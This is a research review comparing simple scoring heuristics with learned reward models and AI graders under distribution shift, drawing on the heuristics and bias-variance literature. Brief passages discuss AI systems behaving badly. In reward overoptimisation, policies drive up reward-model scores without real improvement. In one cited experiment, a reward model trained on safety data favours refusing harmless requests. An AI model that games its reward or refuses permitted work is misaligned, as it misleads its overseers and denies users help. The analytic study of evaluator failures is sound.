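# Do simple heuristics outperform learned reward models and AI graders out of distribution?

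## What is being compared, and what counts as out of distribution

Developers of large language models need to score more text than people could read, sometimes millions of responses while training one chatbot. Two kinds of program do most of this scoring. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on records of which responses people or other AI systems preferred, and it returns a number for each response. An *AI grader*, or LLM judge, is a language model that reads a response along with grading instructions and returns a verdict. Both are *learned evaluators*, as are the trained quality metrics used in machine translation, because what they score highly depends on data rather than a hand-written rule.

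A program can score answers by much simpler rules, such as preferring the longer of two answers or counting the phrases an answer shares with a good reference answer. Research on human judgement has found that rules that ignore most of the available information sometimes predict new cases better than fitted statistical models, especially when data are few and noisy. It is unclear whether this carries over to learned evaluators. The question is pressing when an evaluator scores inputs unlike its training data. This happens constantly because users, subjects and the models under evaluation keep changing.

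### Reward models

Training begins with pairs. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer then takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, it makes the probability that response A beats response B the logistic function of the difference of their scores:

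P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model gives a response a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score means little on its own. Fitting minimises the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all pairs. A pair ranked correctly by three points has a loss of about 0.05, and a pair ranked wrongly by three points has a loss of about 3. The loss doesn't depend on the annotator's reasons, so the model can lower it by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the chosen response, whether that is accuracy or length.

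Reward models for reasoning tasks include outcome reward models, which estimate whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model (called the *policy*) so that its responses earn higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, a developer leaves the policy unchanged, samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers also use reward models to monitor finished systems, estimating whether responses still show the desired behaviour.

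*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used reward models at scale to train 15 generations of the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the team gathered new comparisons, fitted reward models to them and used the scores to train the next chat model. It also filtered the comparisons by difference in length and in number of emoji, to keep the reward model from overfitting to such surface features. The team thus treated simple cues, which this report considers as alternatives to reward models, as a source of error in the training data.

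### AI graders

*RightDiff* (2026) divides current evaluators into three families: language models used through prompting alone, reward models that output only a number, and generative reward models, which write an assessment before stating a preference. The last two families overlap. In *GRAM* (2025), for instance, a language model predicts a label for the better response, and the probability of that label serves as the reward.

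With a typical grader prompt, which the textbook reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the model compares two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, explains its judgment briefly and ends with a verdict. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, but graders do not reliably follow the part about length. Some prompts also include a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used prompts with and without one as baselines. In both cases the grader gave a mark from 1 to 10, but with a reference it first compared the response with an answer by an expert or a stronger model.

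Developers can also fine-tune a grader on examples of judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a teacher model writes explanations and verdicts for pairs whose right verdict the developer already knows. The new grader learns to imitate the correct ones, or to favour them over the incorrect ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they started from and found most of them more robust. However, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which included the specialised judge Prometheus 2 in its tests, concluded that most such judges are too limited for general use. These findings are compatible, since a grader may improve on the kind of case it trained on and still do poorly on other kinds.

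### The simple rivals

A simple heuristic here is a scoring rule with few or no fitted weights. These rules differ considerably, and some depend on substantial outside resources.

| Rule | What it uses | What it leaves out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words or characters | The prompt and all meaning | Nothing else |
| Feature count | Presence of listed features | How much each feature matters for this prompt | The right list, and a detector for each feature |
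| String overlap | Phrases shared with a reference | Paraphrase, and anything absent from the reference | One or more good references |
| Programmatic check | A final answer, a format, a test result | Whatever the check does not cover | A known answer or working tests |
| Untrained encoder | Similarity of meaning to a reference | Human ratings of quality | A reference and a large pre-trained network |

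*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these with human choices on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Always preferring the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time, while two strong reward models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). Length is therefore informative, but only weakly. Consistent with this, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that neither length nor similarity of meaning can separate chosen from rejected responses on its own.

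BLEU, a string-overlap metric from machine translation, did far better. It measures the share of a response's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, that also occur in a reference text. It averages these shares and lowers the result if the response is too short, so a response half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. With five references written by other language models, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. On 889 prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the remaining gap between BLEU and the reward models is small.

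However, much of that success comes from the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both strong models at the time, gave over 72%, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is lower than the length heuristic. BLEU has no fitted weights, but in this set-up it relies on the knowledge of a learned system far larger than the reward models it is compared with. It also did poorly on mathematics, probably because two equivalent expressions can share few symbols.

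Counting features also requires prior knowledge and sometimes a trained model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, described each response by 84 features, among them length, politeness, emotion and whether the response complied with the request. Adding up such cues with equal weights (*tallying*) avoids estimating a weight for each, but someone still has to know whether each cue counts for or against a response. Deciding by the most valid cue on which two options differ (*take-the-best*) also requires ranking the cues by validity, normally using cases with known answers. Detecting a cue like politeness takes a trained model, and Verhoeven and colleagues used language models for the annotation.

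Programmatic checks are the most dependable of the group where they apply. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product the company is retiring, lists exact string matches, text-similarity scores and arbitrary Python code alongside prompted model graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. In its example, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), answer checkers need a reference answer, while reward models and judges do not but are prone to overconfidence and exploitation.

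Unlike the other heuristics, the untrained encoder is a large neural network. BERTScore, for example, uses an encoder's internal representations to measure how similar the words of a translation are to those of a reference. "Untrained" here means that nobody has fitted the encoder to human ratings of quality. This makes it a useful control, because if it keeps its accuracy on new material while a version fitted to ratings loses accuracy, the cause is the fitting rather than the size of the network.

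### Kinds of shift

Test cases are *out of sample* if they are new but come from the same source as the training data, and *out of distribution* if they come from a different source. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines the second case as a difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs X and right answers Y. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and right answer doesn't, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. For example, if a company decides that medical questions should now get short answers with a referral to a doctor, a detailed answer that used to be preferred over a short referral would now be rated below it.

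Distribution shift also affects rules without fitted weights. "Prefer the longer answer" has no training data, but it is useful only where longer answers tend to be better, and the medical policy would immediately make it favor worse answers.

For evaluators, it helps to split the input further. Singh and colleagues treat it as a question plus two responses, and let the questions and the responses vary separately. LeVine and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with a small reward model for English summaries, translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both, so unfamiliar responses caused most of the drop for that one model.

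Responses also change whenever a better model appears. Singh and colleagues trained graders on the output of older, weaker models and tested them on the output of newer, stronger ones. Every grader lost accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics. At least part of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test responses, because retraining on strong responses consistently recovered some accuracy on the same test. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the errors of strong models are harder to spot. The graders also did worse on new questions from the same collection as their training questions, which is an out-of-sample failure that can occur without a shift in distribution.

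A change of domain, say from news to medicine, usually changes both the questions and the responses, and may also change what counts as a good response. Experiments that change the domain therefore tend to mix covariate and concept shift.

Training a policy causes a shift of its own. A reward model learns from responses that the policy produced at the start. Each update then moves the policy away from that starting point, in whatever direction the reward model scores highly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as covariate shift under *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. The fit is then a compromise, and the best compromise for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's.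 In their notation, if θ° minimises the expected loss L on the starting policy's responses and θ* minimises it on the current policy's, then on the current policy's responses

L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

and the gap does not close with more data from the starting policy. In practice the score can go on rising while human judges see no improvement or even a decline, which researchers call overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy has become more likely to produce. The usual, cruder remedy is a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it began.

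### Three different questions

Papers on this subject report three kinds of result that readers easily confuse. The example below uses invented accuracies to distinguish them. The learned evaluator and the simple rule are both tested on familiar data first, and then on four new distributions.

| Test data | Learned evaluator | Simple rule | Lead of the learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 65% | +15 points |
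| New, A | 72% | 55% | +17 points |
| New, B | 72% | 66% | +6 points |
| New, C | 60% | 66% | −6 points |
| New, D | 80% | 83% | −3 points |

The learned evaluator loses accuracy in A, B and C. In A the simple rule loses even more, so the new data are probably just harder, and the case for the learned evaluator is slightly stronger than before.

In B, the learned evaluator's lead over the heuristic shrinks from 15 points to 6. That is a weakness and a good reason to collect more varied training data, but the learned evaluator is still the better choice.

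The heuristic outperforms the learned model only in C and D. In D, the learned model loses no accuracy, but the heuristic does better because the new data happen to suit it.

Most experiments measure only the loss of accuracy. LeVine and colleagues tested no simple rule, and Singh and colleagues compared graders with other graders. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also measured the lead of trained translation metrics over BLEU and two other surface metrics. The lead shrank sharply on biomedical text, but COMET, a widely used trained metric, was still the most accurate metric tested there, so this result belongs in row B.

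For a result like C or D, we would also need to check how the researcher chose the rule. The 84 features of Verhoeven and colleagues give 168 possible one-feature rules, because each feature could count for or against a response. The best of these rules will look good by luck on a small test set, so the comparison is fair only if the researcher fixes the rule before seeing the new data.

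## The case for simple rules: ignoring information can reduce error

The argument for simple rules comes from psychologists' research on judgement, which compared ways of predicting outcomes such as a student's grades. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. The standard way to set the weights is multiple regression, which finds the ones that best fit past cases. In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes called models with such optimal weights *proper* and other linear models *improper*. Many studies had already shown that proper models predict better than clinicians' intuition. Dawes argued that improper models do too, and that giving every cue the same weight is "quite robust".

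One of Dawes's rules subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex, and predicts a happy marriage if the result is positive. In data from a colleague of his, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). The rule was right for 40 of 42 couples, so fitted weights could hardly have done better. The sample is tiny, but later small studies had similar results.

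Equal weights still require some knowledge. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of the finding, which assumes that the cues have some validity and are put on a common scale. Dawes believed that people are good at choosing the cues and at telling whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome.

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton later made a bolder claim in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). They argue that there is typically a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, even when neither takes any time or effort (the less-is-more effect). They therefore reject the common view that people use heuristics only to save effort and lose some accuracy by doing so. They do not claim that heuristics are always more accurate, or that using the least information is best. In their view, no rule is accurate in itself, and research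 should establish which environments suit which rule.

### Take-the-best on a pair of cities

Take-the-best is the central heuristic in this work. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using the 83 cities with over 100,000 people and nine yes-or-no cues. A cue's validity is how often it identifies the larger city when only one of the two has the feature. For example, when only one city had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger in 87% of cases.

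Take-the-best consists of three rules:

- **Search:** go through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
- **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- **Decision:** choose the city that has the feature.

In the original version, a person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. A person who has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne goes through this list in order.

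| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | **yes** | **no** |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
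| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

The search stops at the fifth cue and correctly selects Hamburg, which had 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 0.95 million. It does not use the licence plate cue, which favours Cologne. Tallying all nine cues gives each city a score of five, so the choice is a guess.

The same procedure, take-the-best, wrongly picks Dortmund as larger than Essen, which had about 28,000 more inhabitants. The two cities have the same values on the first two cues, but only Dortmund had a top-league team, so that cue decides the choice and no combination of later cues can overrule it.

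In this first contest, take-the-best matched or beat five methods, including multiple regression, that used all the cues. But the contest covered only one task, so a general claim required more data and a stricter test.

### Twenty data sets

In the early studies of equal weights, researchers fitted the regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other, but they did not put equal weights through the same procedure. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this flaw in 1999. They collected 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology, including ten from a textbook on regression. Every task was to compare two objects, for example to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method on half of a data set, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times.

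Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the training halves of the data best but did worse than both tallying and take-the-best on the test halves. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while regression and tallying used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the outcome beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to trail regression by 5 to 10 percentage points.

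*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports each method's accuracy on the test halves, including two methods that the usual summary leaves out. *Minimalist* works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order. *Naive Bayes* combines the estimated validities of all cues as if the cues were independent.

| Method | Learned from the training half | Accuracy with yes-or-no cues | Accuracy with cues as measured |
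|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Direction of each cue | 65% | not given |
| Multiple regression | Weight of each cue | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | Direction of each cue | 69% | not given |
| Take-the-best | Direction and order of cues | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | Validity of each cue | 73% | not given |

The heuristics' lead over regression is small and depends on the format of the cues. The well-known comparison converted every measurement to yes or no, for instance a temperature to "high" or "not high". With the original measurements, regression gained 8 points and matched take-the-best. In the yes-or-no format, naive Bayes, which discards no cue, beat both heuristics.

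These results therefore show only that, on data sets of this size, a method could ignore how the cues depend on one another without losing accuracy. They don't show that a single good reason is generally better than many. The narrower result is still surprising, because much of what regression does is adjust for those dependencies.

### Bias, variance and noise

The explanation that Gigerenzer and Brighton offer is statistical. Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size from the same source and fitting a method to each. The average of the resulting predictions is the method's typical answer. *Bias* is the gap between this typical answer and the truth. *Variance* measures how widely the predictions from individual samples scatter around the typical answer. *Noise* is variation in the outcome that no method could predict. For squared errors, the three add up:

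Total error = bias² + variance + noise

A flexible method can represent many patterns, so its bias is low. But it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) illustrates this with an invented cubic curve of daily temperatures over a year. Each sample consists of 30 noisy readings from the curve. A quadratic is biased because it cannot reproduce a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree ten can, but it also fits the noise and predicts the unobserved days less accurately than the quadratic.

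The same trade-off can be calculated exactly for equal weights. Suppose that five cues determine an outcome y as follows:

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.2x₄ + 0.1x₅ + noise

The cues are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. Two methods, neither of which fits an intercept, learn from n training cases and predict new cases from the same distribution. Each method's *excess error* is its expected squared error on a new case minus the noise variance, which no method can avoid.

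Least-squares regression estimates all five weights. Over many samples its estimates average out to the true weights, so it has no bias and its excess error is pure variance:

Regression: 5 / (n − 6)

The 5 is the number of weights the method estimates. The formula subtracts 6 from n because chance correlations among the cues make the weights hard to estimate separately in small samples.

The equal-weights method adds up the five cues and estimates only one number, by which it multiplies the sum. The best value for this number is 0.3, the average of the true weights. The individual weights are then wrong by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.10. This is the squared bias, and no amount of data removes it. Estimating the multiplier adds a little variance:

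Equal weights: 0.10 + 1.1 / (n − 2)

The 1.1 is the noise variance plus the 0.10 that the method cannot represent, which acts as additional noise during fitting.

| Training cases | Excess error, regression | Excess error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.250 | 0.238 |
| 20 | 0.357 | 0.161 |
| 46 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.101 |

With 20 cases, equal weights have less than half the excess error of regression. Including unavoidable noise, the total error is 1.161 for equal weights and 1.357 for regression, a reduction of about 14%. The methods tie at 46 cases. With more cases, regression has the lower error, and the gap grows because its excess error keeps falling towards zero while that of equal weights cannot fall below 0.10.

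With 15 or fewer training cases, regression does worse than ignoring every cue and always predicting the average outcome, which has an excess error of 0.55.

All of this concerns new cases from the same distribution, and a distribution shift can break the tie in favor of either method. Reducing variance also doesn't require discarding cues. Ridge regression, for example, keeps every cue but shrinks the fitted weights, which is close to treating a simple rule as a prior assumption that data can revise.

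### The conditions that favour equal weights

Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), as summarised by Gigerenzer and Brighton, identified conditions under which tallying does well. The cues should explain at most half of the variation in the outcome (an R² of 0.5 or less), there should be ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues should be correlated with one another.

The five-cue example fits this guidance and helps explain it. Its R² is 0.35, and the tie comes at 46 cases, or about nine per cue. If the noise variance doubles to 2, the tie moves to 86 cases because regression needs more data to estimate its five weights. The tie also moves to 86 if the noise variance stays at 1 but every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5. Correlated cues carry overlapping information, so giving one too much weight and another too little does half as much damage.

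The result also depends on the true weights. If they were all equal, the simple method would have no bias, and regression would never match it. If a single cue carried the whole signal, at the same total strength, regression would predict better from 16 cases on. Take-the-best, which ignores the less valid cues, suits such an environment better than equal weighting does. With yes-or-no cues, it makes the same choices as a linear model if both rank the cues in the same order and each weight is at least as large as all the later ones combined, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1.

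Simple rules have done well in practical forecasting, where data are often noisy and scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of 15 ways to divide money among investments. Fourteen were optimising methods that estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data, and the other split the money equally, using no data. Over seven investment problems, the equal split ranked first on certainty-equivalent returns, which adjust returns for risk, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, another measure of return relative to risk. None of the optimising methods consistently earned better returns than the equal split.

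They also cite a study of how shops can tell which customers have stopped buying. Experienced managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information.

### Tiny samples and guessed directions

Critics objected that take-the-best only looks simple, because someone first has to work out the order of the cues. For the German cities, this takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore tested how much accuracy the heuristic loses when it has very little data to learn the order from. They used 19 of the 20 earlier data sets, trained each method on two to ten objects, and repeated this 5,000 times for each sample size.

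With two training objects, tallying was the most accurate method. From three to ten, take-the-best was the most accurate when it used the cues as measured, by more than 5 percentage points on average. It reached 74% accuracy with seven objects, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half of each data set. Regression on the same measurements needed nine training objects to overtake tallying and six to beat minimalist, which picks its cues at random. This is better evidence for the heuristics than the 1999 tie, because this time regression had the cues in their original form and still lost.

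Take-the-best owed this success to learning the right direction for each cue, meaning whether the cue raised or lowered the prediction, rather than to finding the right cue order. In the smallest samples, the correlation between its accuracy and the number of correct directions was between 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation between its accuracy and the correctness of the cue order never exceeded 0.2 at any sample size. With two training objects, it put the most valid cue first only 17% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Directions are also easy to learn. Two objects gave the correct direction of a cue about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%.

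The researchers then tested the heuristics without any training data. They asked 50 students in Berlin to guess the directions of 51 cues in ten of the data sets, and the students were right 67% of the time. Using the majority's guess for each cue, take-the-best and tallying both scored 60% over the ten data sets, compared with 68% and 67% when they learned from half of the data.

That average combines two very different sets of results. In seven data sets, where the students' intuitions were mostly right, both heuristics scored 68% with the guessed directions, as good as or better than with training data. In the other three, on mammals' sleep, highway accidents and fuel consumption, they scored 42% and 41%, worse than chance. For example, people expect lower speed limits to go with fewer accidents, but in these data they went with more. The researchers grouped the data sets only after seeing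 the students' answers, so the split illustrates how wrong guesses can reduce accuracy but doesn't show how often they do.

A simple rule can tolerate quite inaccurate weights, but a wrong sign on an important cue can make it much less accurate. In the five-cue example, if equal weighting uses the wrong sign for the weakest cue, its squared bias rises from 0.10 to 0.21, and it still beats regression with 20 training cases. With the wrong sign for the strongest cue, its squared bias is 0.50, and regression easily beats it.

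### The dispute over larger samples

Multiple regression is not a very demanding benchmark. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best on the German cities with four more flexible methods: a small neural network with two hidden units, two methods that judged a new pair of cities by its similarity to known pairs, and C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. The 83 cities form 6,806 pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The researchers trained every model on a share of these pairs and tested it on all 6,806.

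Take-the-best was the most accurate method when training data were scarce, but the complex models overtook it when given most or all of the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton put the crossover at about 40% of the data. Chater and colleagues reported that take-the-best did almost as well as its rivals even with plentiful data, and that all the methods performed too similarly for accuracy to be a strong reason to prefer one as a model of human thinking. They also doubted that using few cues is an advantage for the brain, because it may be able to process many cues in parallel.

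In 2006 Brighton objected to the test because it included the training cases. A model trained on 80% of the pairs had already seen 80% of the test questions, along with their answers. A flexible model can exploit this by memorising them, while take-the-best can memorise little because it learns only an order and a direction for each cue. The problem also grows with the size of the training set, and the complex models had appeared to win when the training set was large. According to Chater and colleagues, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who favoured take-the-best, had also tested their methods on the full set of cities in 1996.

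When Brighton tested the methods on cases not used for training, take-the-best predicted city populations better than every other method at every sample size. An analysis of 20 data sets indicated that this was the usual pattern. Brighton and Gigerenzer later showed learning curves for four of the tasks: predicting city populations, house prices, mammal lifespans and the number of species on the Galápagos islands. Take-the-best was more accurate than a nearest-neighbour method, two decision-tree algorithms and a variant of take-the-best at most sample sizes, and in some tasks at all of them.

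This reply removes the evidence that complex models overtake take-the-best on the city task. The task had only 83 cities, so the reply cannot rule out that complex models would do so with more data. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that the learning curves of two methods can cross, so the better method depends on the sample size.

### An unbiased heuristic that loses

The variant of take-the-best in these comparisons, known as the *greedy* version, differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing the most valid cue, it sets aside the pairs that cue decides, recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, and repeats the process for each further cue. It therefore accounts for dependencies between cues, which ordinary take-the-best ignores. On the city data, accounting for these dependencies reduced its accuracy to about the level of the more complex methods.

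Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an environment in which the extra work reduces error. Each object has a series of yes-or-no cues, written as ones and zeros, and its value is the number they spell in binary. With three cues, 011 has the value 3 and 100 has the value 4. The larger of two such numbers is the one with a 1 at the first digit where they differ, so take-the-best is always right if it has the cues in the right order. It therefore has no bias, and the outcomes have no noise. Yet when both versions had to learn the order from samples in an environment with six cues, ordinary take-the-best made more errors than its greedy version, almost entirely because its variance was higher.

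The cue validities suggest why. Over all pairs of objects, the validities of the six cues are 1.00, 0.75, 0.63, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.52. The last few are so close that a small sample will often put them in the wrong order. The greedy version chooses each next cue using only the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. In those pairs, the correct next cue is right 100% of the time and the runner-up only 75%. In this environment, taking account of dependencies therefore makes the order easier to learn, which lowers the variance.

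The opposite happened in a second artificial environment, where the cues were highly correlated and each cue always gave the right answer when two objects differed on it. Ordinary take-the-best won there, again because it had lower variance. So a simple rule, even one that can represent the right answer perfectly, may not have the lower variance that the argument for simple rules depends on. Researchers have to check by testing the rule against its rivals at the sample size they will have in practice.

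## The case for learned evaluators, and for treating simple rules as priors

In the comparisons between heuristics and regression, every method learned a few weights from a small sample, with no prior training. A reward model has billions of weights, takes the whole response as input instead of a list of cues, and is trained on a vast amount of text before it is trained on preference labels. Someone who trusts learned evaluators can therefore accept the results on cities and house prices but deny that they apply to reward models.

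### Pretraining as extra data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. This *pretraining* gives the network a representation of language that reflects much of what sentences mean. A reward model starts from that network, so the preference labels only have to adjust the representation towards the differences that matter to the raters.

Earlier training on a related task can reduce the number of labels a model needs. In the five-cue example, suppose that training left a model with weights that each miss the true value by 0.05. Its excess error is then 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 before it sees any labels for the new task. Regression without the earlier training needs 406 labelled cases to do as well. Equal weights never do as well, because their error cannot fall below 0.10.

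A reward model's accuracy also depends heavily on the weights it starts from. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion weights on about 70,000 pairs of responses from two safety data sets. They then tested the models on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known right choices. The model that started from the default Llama 3.1 weights ranked 66.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 82.7% for one that started from Skywork, an existing reward model. Skywork had already learned from preferences, so pretraining alone does not explain the gain.

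Defenders of simple rules can reply that pretraining doesn't correct noise or bias in the labels, and the same experiment supports them. On four tests with requests that should be refused, the 66.6% model preferred the refusal 84.5% to 99.3% of the time. When a request only sounded dangerous and should have been answered, it preferred the answer 13.6% of the time. A Llama 3.1 model of the same size, prompted as a judge without this training, got 72.8% of those harmless cases right. The network had apparently learned from the safety data to favor refusals, and had become worse at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones than it could have been before the training.

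More labels from the same raters would not correct their bias. Suppose raters in the five-cue example give the weakest cue a weight of 0.5 when its true weight is 0.1. With unlimited labels, regression reproduces the raters' weights exactly and has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for equal weights fitted to the same labels. The gap is small because the simple rule's one multiplier is also fitted to the biased labels.

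### Very large models and double descent

A model with eight billion weights and 70,000 training pairs has over 100,000 weights per pair. On the classical view of variance, it should fit all the noise in the sample and predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed why this need not happen. In one experiment, they fitted models with more and more random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error first fell and then rose, as the classical view implies. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training image exactly (the *interpolation threshold*) and its classifications were no better than guesses. With still more features, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum, a pattern called *double descent*.

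At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the sample, and those weights often have to be very large to reproduce the noise. Beyond the threshold, many sets fit equally well, and the fitting procedure selects the one with the smallest weights, which gives a smoother function. In a demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

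The five-cue example behaves in a similar way if we add irrelevant cues to the five real ones. Take 100 training cases and p cues in total. Below 99 cues, the excess error of regression is p / (99 − p). Above 101 cues, choosing the smallest weights that fit the sample gives

Excess error = 100 / (p − 101) + 0.55 × (1 − 100/p)

The first term is variance, and the second is squared bias, which arises because a fit to 100 cases can recover only a fraction 100/p of the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of regression as one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent.

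| Cues | Variance | Squared bias | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.05 | 11.16 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Variance almost disappears in the largest model, but total error falls only to 0.55, the same as always predicting the average outcome. The small model with the five real cues has one eleventh of that error. A larger model can therefore have almost no variance and still miss the signal. On the digits, error fell lower in the second descent than in the first because smooth functions suit that task. So the case for large reward models depends on pretraining as well as size, because the network must already represent responses in a way that lets a small adjustment separate good ones from bad.

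Later work has also made double descent look less important for language models. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the curve appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for neural networks. They don't expect the effect when developers use suitable *regularisation*, meaning any technique that restrains the fit, such as stopping training early. This may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent peak. Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model and traces it back to three decades before the work of Belkin and colleagues.

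Noisy labels make the double descent peak worse, which matters for preference data. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), error usually fell as networks grew, and double descent appeared when the researchers added noise to the training labels. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that more noise raises the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) notes that averaging several networks can remove the peak. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with partly wrong answers, and some kinds of network stopped improving with size. The right amount of regularisation may have helped those networks more than extra capacity.

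So a large model doesn't necessarily have high variance, and the small-sample argument isn't a reason to dismiss a reward model for having too many weights. But double descent doesn't show that the model will handle unfamiliar input, because Belkin and colleagues assumed that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

### What a simple rule cannot see

The other argument for learned evaluators concerns bias. Asked for the capital of Australia, one chatbot answers "The capital is Canberra" and another "The capital is Melbourne". The length rule picks the wrong answer because it is one letter longer. Counting polite phrases or checking the format gives a tie. More examples won't improve these rules, because the information they need is in the meaning of the words. A reward model can, in principle, learn the difference.

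Gigerenzer and Brighton's bias-variance argument is a weak defence of using length to judge chatbot answers, where reward models were clearly more accurate. The argument is stronger where labels are misleading, because a length rule cannot learn to favour refusals from a lopsided data set, although it may favour bad answers for other reasons. Rules that compare a response with a reference can also detect some errors of meaning if the reference is right. However, a trained translation metric still outperformed string overlap, even on biomedical text.

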